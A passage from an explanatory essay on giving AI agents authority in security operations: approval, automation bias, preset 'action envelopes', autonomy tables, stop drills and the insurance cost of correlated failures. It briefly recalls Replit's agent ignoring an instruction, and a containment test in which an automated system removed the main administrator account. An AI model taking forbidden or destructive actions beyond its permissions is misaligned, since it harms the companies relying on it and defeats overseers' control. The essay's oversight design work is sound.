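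Human approval isn't always a formality, though. Analysts at the university SOC deleted the tool's recommended action in nearly a third of tickets. They often had reason to disagree with the tool, and a better one might have made them less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if an agent is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of its requests. But a reviewer who approves 1,000 requests in a row from that agent has let through about 30 mistakes. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the agent with how often it is wrong.

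Ghanem also predicts that, at high volume, carefully auditing a sample of actions will catch more mistakes than approving every action. That is true only if approvers catch very few mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 1,000 actions, of which 30 are wrong. Checking them all leaves 29 seconds for each, while checking 100 at random leaves almost five minutes for each. If the careful check catches 80% of the mistakes in the sample, the reviewer finds 2.4 of the 30 on average. Checking every action finds more than that if the reviewer catches over 8% of mistakes at the faster pace.

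The audit still has advantages, because the 970 correct actions don't have to wait and the reviewer has time to find out why a mistake happened. But the reviewer finds mistakes after the action, so an audit suits only actions that a company can undo.

Happe and colleagues, writing about AI tools for attacking systems, point out that human approval helps well-meaning operators prevent accidents but doesn't stop malicious ones, who can approve the harmful action themselves. A company that worries about its own administrators also needs two-person control.

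### What happens to people's skills

Bainbridge's argument implies that analysts who stop judging alerts will get worse at it. The evidence for this in security is indirect. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. This is evidence that people over-rely on an assistant while they have it, but it doesn't show that their skills fade.

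The effect on training new analysts is more speculative. Suppose a SOC loses one senior analyst a year, and one junior in three becomes senior after three years. To replace that senior, it must hire three juniors a year, which keeps about nine on staff. If automation cuts that number to three, the SOC produces one new senior every three years instead of one a year. The shortage of seniors would take years to appear, long after the savings began.

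This may be too pessimistic. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spend most of a shift copying values between browser tabs, which probably teaches them little. A junior who spent the same hours checking alerts that a machine had closed might learn faster. But a SOC would have to organise that work deliberately, since its daily operations would no longer depend on the junior.

PHP shows why the supply of experts matters. The foundation says the fix stalled partly because few developers understood the relevant code deeply, and those who did were busy.

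### Five questions about each action

Ghanem's answer to both sides is to stop asking whether a SOC should be autonomous and to ask five questions about each kind of action:

- **Consequence:** How much harm does the action do if it is wrong?
- **Reversibility:** Can the company undo it, and how quickly? Ghanem considers this the most important question because a reversible error is only a cost.
- **Urgency:** Does the decision have to happen before a competent person could review it?
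- **Checkability:** Can something independent of the model, such as a test or a formal proof, confirm the result?
- **Exposure:** Can an attacker influence what the model reads, or does the action change the defence itself?

The answers set an upper limit on the machine's freedom:

| Most freedom the machine may have | When | Ghanem's example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without supervision | Little harm, quick automatic undo, a good independent check and little exposure | Removing duplicate alerts |
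| Acts within limits set beforehand | Too urgent to review, and either reversible or checkable | Blocking an address for a limited time |
| Acts after approval | Serious harm or hard to undo, with time for review | Merging code that handles logins |
| Gives advice only | Hard to check, and either harmful if wrong or exposed to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
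| Drafts at most, and a person decides | Changes to the machine's limits, goals or model, or turning off a control | Widening the limits in the second row |

These conditions can conflict. Isolating a laptop because of its logs is urgent and reversible, which puts it in the second row. But an attacker may have written the log entries, and if nothing else can confirm them, the action also belongs in the fourth row. Ghanem leaves the thresholds to each company. A company could reasonably settle a conflict by comparing the harm of waiting for a person with the harm of acting wrongly.

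Ghanem would not let the machine take an urgent action that is also harmful and impossible to undo. An attack could then go on while the company looks for someone to decide, so the company should try to find a smaller action that it can undo, such as cutting one connection instead of shutting down a whole system.

### Limits, an owner and an expiry date

Ghanem calls the limits in the second row an action envelope. A person decides in advance which reversible actions the machine may take and within what bounds. The machine then acts at its own speed, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. Any action outside the envelope needs approval or is unavailable to the machine.

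This compromise gives Aubley and other advocates a response at machine speed while preserving the human decision critics want, made earlier and with time to think. In *Assume Autonomy*, Ferguson (2026) similarly urges security leaders to rethink authority and oversight before decisions at machine speed outpace human control. The compromise is weakest against unforeseen attacks, because whoever sets the envelope has to imagine the situations in which the machine will act.

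A company also needs a record of what it has allowed AI to do. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table with a row for every workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and what triggers a review of the decision, including an expiry date. Without the table, a team has to reconstruct its policy from tool settings and people's memories.

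The expiry date counters a tendency to trust a system more after every quiet month, even if nobody attacked it. A new model version should also reopen the decision. The company has to enforce each row through the tool's permissions, because an instruction alone didn't stop Replit's agent.

### Five actions compared

The answers below are for an imaginary company with an online shop.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | How long can it wait? | Independent check | Attacker's influence |
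|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a phishing report | Usually small, occasionally a breach | Yes, if somebody notices | Hours | Other reports of the same email | High |
| Isolate a laptop | About $500 | Within minutes | Minutes | A separate alert from the laptop | High |
| Isolate the payment server | Lost sales | It can reconnect the server but not recover every sale | Minutes | A separate alert from the server | High |
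| Merge a patch | From a small fault to an outage | Usually, by restoring the old version | Days, or hours during attacks | Tests, proofs of the flaw, fuzzing | Low, unless the attacker supplied the patch |
| Change access policy | Strangers may reach confidential data | It can restore the rule but not recover copied data | Usually days | Few | High |

From these answers, the company could fill in a shortened version of Zeltser's table:

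| Action | What the machine may do alone | What a person decides | Who answers for it | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a phishing report | Close it on positive evidence that the email is harmless | Everything else, plus a weekly sample | Head of the SOC | 6 months |
| Isolate a laptop | Isolate up to 20 an hour, each on two separate signs of compromise | Further isolations and all reconnections | Head of the SOC | 6 months |
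| Isolate the payment server | Block its connections to unfamiliar addresses | Full isolation | Head of payments | 3 months |
| Merge a patch | Release a tested patch to 1% of machines, then the rest, and undo it if faults appear | Patches to login, encryption or permission code | Head of engineering | 6 months |
| Change access policy | Suspend an ordinary account for up to four hours | Every grant of access and every lasting change, with two people approving | Chief information security officer | 3 months |

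Anyone can reopen a wrongly closed phishing report, but someone has to read it first, which is the reason for the weekly sample. With 1,000 reports a week and the 80% precision and recall assumed earlier, the agent would label 881 emails safe, 24 of them wrongly. An analyst who read 50 of the 881 without seeing the agent's verdicts would need about 48 minutes and would find roughly one malicious email a week. After three months the company would have about 15, enough for a rough estimate of how many the agent misses.

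Isolating a laptop is well suited to automation within preset limits, but a person should decide when to reconnect it. A time limit works for a blocked address, but an attacker inside a laptop could wait for it to reconnect. The company should also keep spare laptops for its security team, because an attacker could try to get the team's machines isolated first.

**Isolating the payment server** is a harder case. Suppose the shop sells $60,000 of goods an hour and a manager can reverse a wrong isolation in ten minutes, so a mistake costs $10,000. Suppose also that waiting half an hour for approval during a real attack costs $200,000. By the formula used earlier, isolation is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds 10,000 ÷ 210,000, or about 5%, which seems to favour letting the machine act.

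If the system shut down the shop at every alarm, an attacker who could trigger the alarm every ten minutes would keep it closed. Blocking only unfamiliar addresses loses few sales if the alarm is false, and it may still stop card data from leaving. The company also has to decide what happens if the manager doesn't answer the phone. The narrow block can stay in place while the system calls the next person on a list.

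Whether a person needs to approve **merging a patch** depends on the quality of the checks. Ghanem would let a machine release its own patch within set limits if the company has reliable tests and can restore the old version automatically. Restoring the old version won't repair customer records that a bad patch has already corrupted, so the first stage of the release covers only 1% of machines. A patch should still be scrutinized after it passes the tests, because a fix can be incomplete. CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency response team, lists phpAfterShell, a later flaw that survived the PHP2Shell fix.

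**Changing access policy** should stay with people because a mistaken grant can expose data for good. The automated system can suspend access temporarily, since a mistaken suspension ends after four hours. The envelope lets it suspend only ordinary accounts, because removing the main administrator account broke the machine in one of the containment tests described earlier.

Ghanem wants the person accountable for an envelope to be independent of the team that builds or runs the model. In a company with two administrators, that person might be a finance director who understands the cost of an outage but not the logs. This can work if the director can refuse a wider envelope and someone explains the evidence in plain terms.

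### What law and guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene or stop them. According to Ghanem, the law also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on the system. These duties don't require a person to approve every action, so an action envelope with a working stop control could plausibly satisfy them.

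Many security tools probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A tool that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats might be treated differently, so a company that uses one should take legal advice.

Guidance, such as David C's advice on prompt injection for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is broader than the law but less binding. Zeltser quotes SANS Institute guidelines that call for "clearly delineated permissions" and human oversight of "critical operations". The guidelines leave each company to decide which operations are critical, and many haven't. In SANS's 2026 survey, 41% of organisations used generative AI for security under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally with no policy.

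### Keeping reviewers useful

Parasuraman and Manzey found that instruction does little to prevent automation bias, so telling reviewers about it is unlikely to be enough. Changing the work itself is more promising.

The simplest change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance. It takes longer because reviewers have to examine the evidence instead of skimming a conclusion, so it suits the payment server and the access policy better than hundreds of phishing reports. Ghanem proposes testing the hypothesis that it also makes security reviewers' mistakes less like the machine's.

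Reviewers also need to see mistakes regularly to stay alert. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people became vigilant again when the system's reliability varied. If a reviewer sees 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, a real mistake comes up about once every 20 working days. Planting one wrong request a day gives the reviewer regular practice and lets the company measure how often the reviewer catches mistakes. The software must block the planted action even if the reviewer approves it.

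The measurement will be rough at first. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted mistakes has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones, so the company should base them on the agent's past errors.

Practicing without the AI protects analysts' triage skills. A SOC could turn off the AI for one shift a month and have analysts triage a sample of alerts by hand, including some with known answers. If their results fall from one quarter to the next, the company has direct evidence of skill loss, which is better than relying on Bainbridge's argument.

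Finally, somebody must be able to stop the machine without relying on it, because an attacker who controls the model may also control every check that runs on it. Ghanem recommends regular drills that measure how long stopping takes. If a drill takes 40 minutes and the machine is allowed to isolate 20 laptops an hour, it could isolate another 13 after somebody decides to stop it.

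## Adding up the risk before and after

Drills and audits help a company control an automated system, but they don't show whether the company is safer than before. To find that out, it has to compare its total expected loss before and after automating, including losses from failures that haven't happened yet.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company that runs its security operations by hand has an average of two incidents a year, each costing $1 million. After automating, it has an average of 0.8 a year, each still costing $1 million. It also has a 1% yearly chance that the automation fails badly, perhaps by disabling every computer, at a cost of $50 million.

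| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from ordinary incidents | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Expected loss from the large failure | None | $0.5 million |
| Total expected loss per year | $2.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Largest single loss | $1 million | $50 million |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | $5.4 million | $12.8 million |

Expected loss falls by 35%, but the worst-case loss is 50 times larger. Replacing 20 administrators with three controllers similarly led to fewer harmful acts but more damage from each.

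The two arrangements are equal when 0.8 + 50p = 2.0, where p is the yearly chance of the large failure, so the break-even point is 2.4%. The example favors the manual arrangement because it assumes that people never allow a disaster, although they did at Equifax and Target. If the manual company also had a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, automation would break even at 3.4%.

The company can't learn p from its own records. In 99 years out of 100 it would see only ordinary incidents, and its losses would seem to have fallen by 60%. It would need about 123 years without a large failure to be 95% confident that p was below 2.4%.

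Expected loss also ignores whether the company could survive the $50 million. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose an insurance premium that takes account of bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

The insurer chooses θ and λ. If θ is zero and the ordinary incidents are independent, the automated company pays more than the manual one once λ exceeds about 0.1. Automation can therefore reduce expected loss and still make a company more expensive to insure.

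### When 1,000 organisations share the system

Suppose 1,000 companies like this one automate. If their large failures are independent, about ten companies will each lose $50 million in an average year. If they all rely on one system that fails everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's software did, they usually have no large losses, but in one year in 100 they lose $50 billion between them. As with the 100 hospitals, each company's expected loss is the same either way.

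The difference matters a lot to an insurer, which would collect $500,000 a year from each company to cover the large failure, or $500 million in total. That would roughly pay for ten independent failures a year, but paying for one shared failure would take a century of premiums. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports a similar distinction by Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not a thousand losses at once.

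Adding customers doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure, S is the average loss when one happens and I is the average loss otherwise. In the example, the standard deviation stays at about $5 million per company, almost four times the expected loss. With 1,000 independent companies it would be about $160,000.

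Insurers therefore need to know which customers depend on the same supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls for mapping how many AI agents rely on the same model providers and estimating the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years. An insurer that looked only at one-in-50-year losses would miss the $50 billion. Some insurers exclude such losses from coverage. According to Tom's Hardware, Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not events that could affect many customers at once. A buyer with such a policy would still bear the $50 million itself.

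A government also has to consider harm that neither the buyer nor its insurer pays for. When every company fails on the same day, repair firms can't keep up and customers can't switch to a competitor. If this raised the loss per company above $120 million, automation would be worse than manual work for the 1,000 companies as a group. A buyer that assumed it would fail alone would still estimate its loss at $50 million and automate.

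The buyer also has too little reason to prevent a shared failure. A customer that could halve everyone's chance of failure by paying $1 million for safer updates would refuse, because its own gain would be $250,000 a year, compared with $250 million for the whole group. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, reach the same conclusion with a more general model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that monitoring can't remove the shared risk, so regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. This conclusion follows from their assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action in time, and their numbers are illustrative. The argument is weaker for failures that spread gradually, which a staged release can stop.

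Some evidence points to the same trade-off in cloud computing. *The Drivers of Cyber Risk* finds that companies using cloud services have lower costs from cyber incidents, especially small ones, but warns that dependence on a few large providers probably makes extreme losses more likely.

### What IBM's breach costs can show

The best-known figures on security AI come from an annual study of breach costs by the Ponemon Institute, which IBM sponsors and analyses. IBM (2026) reports that the average breach at 602 organisations cost $4.99 million. Breaches in which attackers used AI cost an average of $6 million, which some coverage, including Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), gives as the average for all breaches.

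Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security had breach costs $1.93 million lower than organisations that used none, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). They also identified and contained breaches 65 days faster, according to Underhill's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). In *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), IBM, which sells security software, describes the $1.93 million as savings that the technology delivered, but the comparison can't show that the technology caused the difference.

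All 602 organisations in IBM's study had suffered a breach, so the study can compare the cost of breaches but not how often they happen. In the worked example, automation reduces the number of incidents but not the cost of each, so IBM's method would show no benefit. It would probably also miss the $50 million failure, because an outage isn't a data breach and the study covers only breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records. That range also excludes cases as large as Equifax and Target.

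Heavy users of AI probably differ from other companies in many ways. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives several comparisons that illustrate this:

| What IBM compared in 2025 | Lower average cost | Higher average cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive use of security AI and automation, or none | $3.62 million | $5.52 million | $1.90 million |
| Little or no shortage of security skills, or a severe one | $3.65 million | $5.22 million | $1.57 million |
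| Security built into software development, or little of it | $3.89 million | $5.02 million | $1.13 million |
| Use of AI-driven insights, or little of it | $3.85 million | $4.90 million | $1.05 million |
| Central analysis of security logs, or little of it | $3.91 million | $4.83 million | $0.92 million |

The gaps add up to $6.57 million, more than the whole cost of a breach at a company without security AI, so they must overlap, presumably because well-run companies tend to do several of these things. Companies with enough skilled staff had costs almost as low as the heavy users of AI, which does not support removing the staff. IBM measured how much AI and automation companies used, but not whether it acted without approval.

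The 2025 edition acknowledges that its sample wasn't scientific, that margins of error therefore don't apply, and that the analysis left out factors that might explain the results. The victims estimated many of the costs.

A comparison of this kind can even make security precautions look harmful. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 Israeli firms and at first found that those with more precautions had more incidents. This is probably because firms invest in security after an attack and attractive targets protect themselves more.

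To correct for this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect incidents only by changing how many precautions a firm takes. Theirs was whether the firm had fully implemented government security guidance from 2017. The result then reversed, and for the riskiest firms, adopting six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The method isn't conclusive, since firms that follow guidance may be more careful in other ways too. But it gives much better evidence of cause than IBM's comparison, and nobody seems to have done the same for security AI.

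### Attackers automate too

Another problem with comparing a company's own records from before and after the change is that attackers may have changed in the meantime. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each leaves when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it. In the model, attackers succeed more often when more flaws are waiting.

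In their main example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders have the capacity to patch 2.5. They then assume that AI multiplies some of the speeds by four:

| Who uses AI | Flaws arriving | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 2.06 |
| Attackers and defenders | 20 | 8.24 |
| Attackers only | 20 | 13.23 |

When attackers and defenders automate equally, the number of exploits quadruples, although attackers still exploit the same 41% of flaws. The increase is exactly proportional in this example, but Yun and colleagues write in their introduction that it can be faster than proportional.

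The result depends a lot on the assumption that flaws also arrive four times faster. If AI sped up patching and attacks without producing or revealing more flaws, defenders could patch ten for every five that arrived, and attackers would find few left to exploit. In another of the paper's examples with the same two-to-one ratio, attackers exploited only about 0.3% of new flaws. The model also covers a single piece of software, treats all flaws as equally serious, and assumes in these examples that events happen at random, regardless of when earlier ones happened. Yun and colleagues checked the queue against more than 4,000 real flaws in open-source software, but that data contains no exploits, so it can't confirm the rates in the table.

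The model is still useful as a warning about before-and-after comparisons. A company that automated at the same time as its attackers would see exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 and might conclude that automation had failed, even though exploits would have risen to 13.23 without automation. A company with several sites can get a fairer comparison by automating a random selection of them first and leaving the rest unchanged for a few months.

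### What to record

Incident counts are too small to settle the matter quickly. At two incidents a year, a company would have a year with at most one incident about 41% of the time by luck alone. Yun and colleagues add that some flaws stay open for a very long time, so a short record can misstate the risk even when nothing has changed. The company therefore needs measures that produce more data than incidents do:

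| Measure | Before automating | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents by cause | The cost and length of each, separating late patches, missed alerts, mistakes and insiders | The same, plus the system's own mistakes, manipulation by attackers and supplier failures |
| Missed threats found later | Reread a random sample of alerts that analysts closed | Reread a random sample that the system closed, without seeing its verdicts |
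| Wrongful containment | Healthy computers, accounts and suppliers that analysts cut off, and the cost | The same for the system, noting whether an attacker provoked it |
| Bad patches | Updates that staff had to undo or that left the flaw open | The same, whoever wrote the patch |
| Near misses | Mistakes that a colleague caught in time | Harmful actions that a limit, a test or a person blocked |
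| Time to detect errors | From an analyst's mistake to its discovery | From the system's mistake to its discovery |
| Time to run without it | How long work continues when the main tool or a senior analyst is unavailable | How long staff can handle the alerts with the system off |

It also helps to log whether each action is reversible and how many machines it affects. Xu and colleagues scored the actions of coding agents on five such features, and leaving out irreversibility distorted their ranking of risky runs more than leaving out reach or uncertainty. Their loss figures came from rules instead of real insurance claims, so a company would need to check the scores against its own incidents.

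Near misses let a company estimate the chance of a large failure without waiting 123 years. Suppose that about once a year the system issues a change that would disable every computer if the staged release didn't stop it. The yearly chance of a large failure is then roughly the chance that the staged release fails to stop such a change. If the company plants 50 harmful test changes and the staged release stops 49, the estimate is 2%, just below the break-even point.

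That estimate is very rough, because one failure in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Limiting the damage from a failure is more reliable than measuring its probability precisely. If the company divides its network so that no single change can cause more than $10 million of damage, the break-even failure rate rises from 2.4% to 12%, so automation would reduce expected loss even if the true rate were 11%.

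### When to reverse the change

A company should decide before it automates which results would make it reverse the change, because afterwards it will have a budget and reputations to defend. Reversing usually means returning one kind of action to human approval, not switching everything off. These results would justify it:

- **The total is higher.** The expected loss, including the large failure, exceeds what the company would expect from manual work against today's attackers. In the example, this happens when the chance of a $50 million failure rises above 2.4%.
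- **The system misses more.** It misses clearly more real threats than analysts did on comparable samples, and its speed doesn't make up for the difference.
- **Containment costs more than it saves.** Over several months, wrongful isolations do more damage than the attacks the system stopped would have done.
- **The system gets past a limit.** If it takes an action that its permissions should have blocked, the company should suspend that power the same day, even if the action did no harm.
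- **Errors surface too late to undo.** If the company keeps backups for 30 days but takes 40 to notice that a patch is corrupting records, the patch is no longer reversible in practice.

A rise in incidents isn't enough to conclude that automation has increased risk if similar companies that still work by hand have seen a larger rise. One wrongly isolated laptop isn't enough either, since the company accepted some such mistakes when it set the limits.

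A company that fails the test of running without the system should respond differently. Most of the computers affected by the CrowdStrike outage were back within ten days, so a team that can handle its alerts by hand for only two days is poorly prepared for a similar failure. The company might be unable to return the work to people because it no longer has enough of them. It should first hire or retrain staff, or arrange a backup system from an unrelated supplier, and delay further automation until it passes the test.
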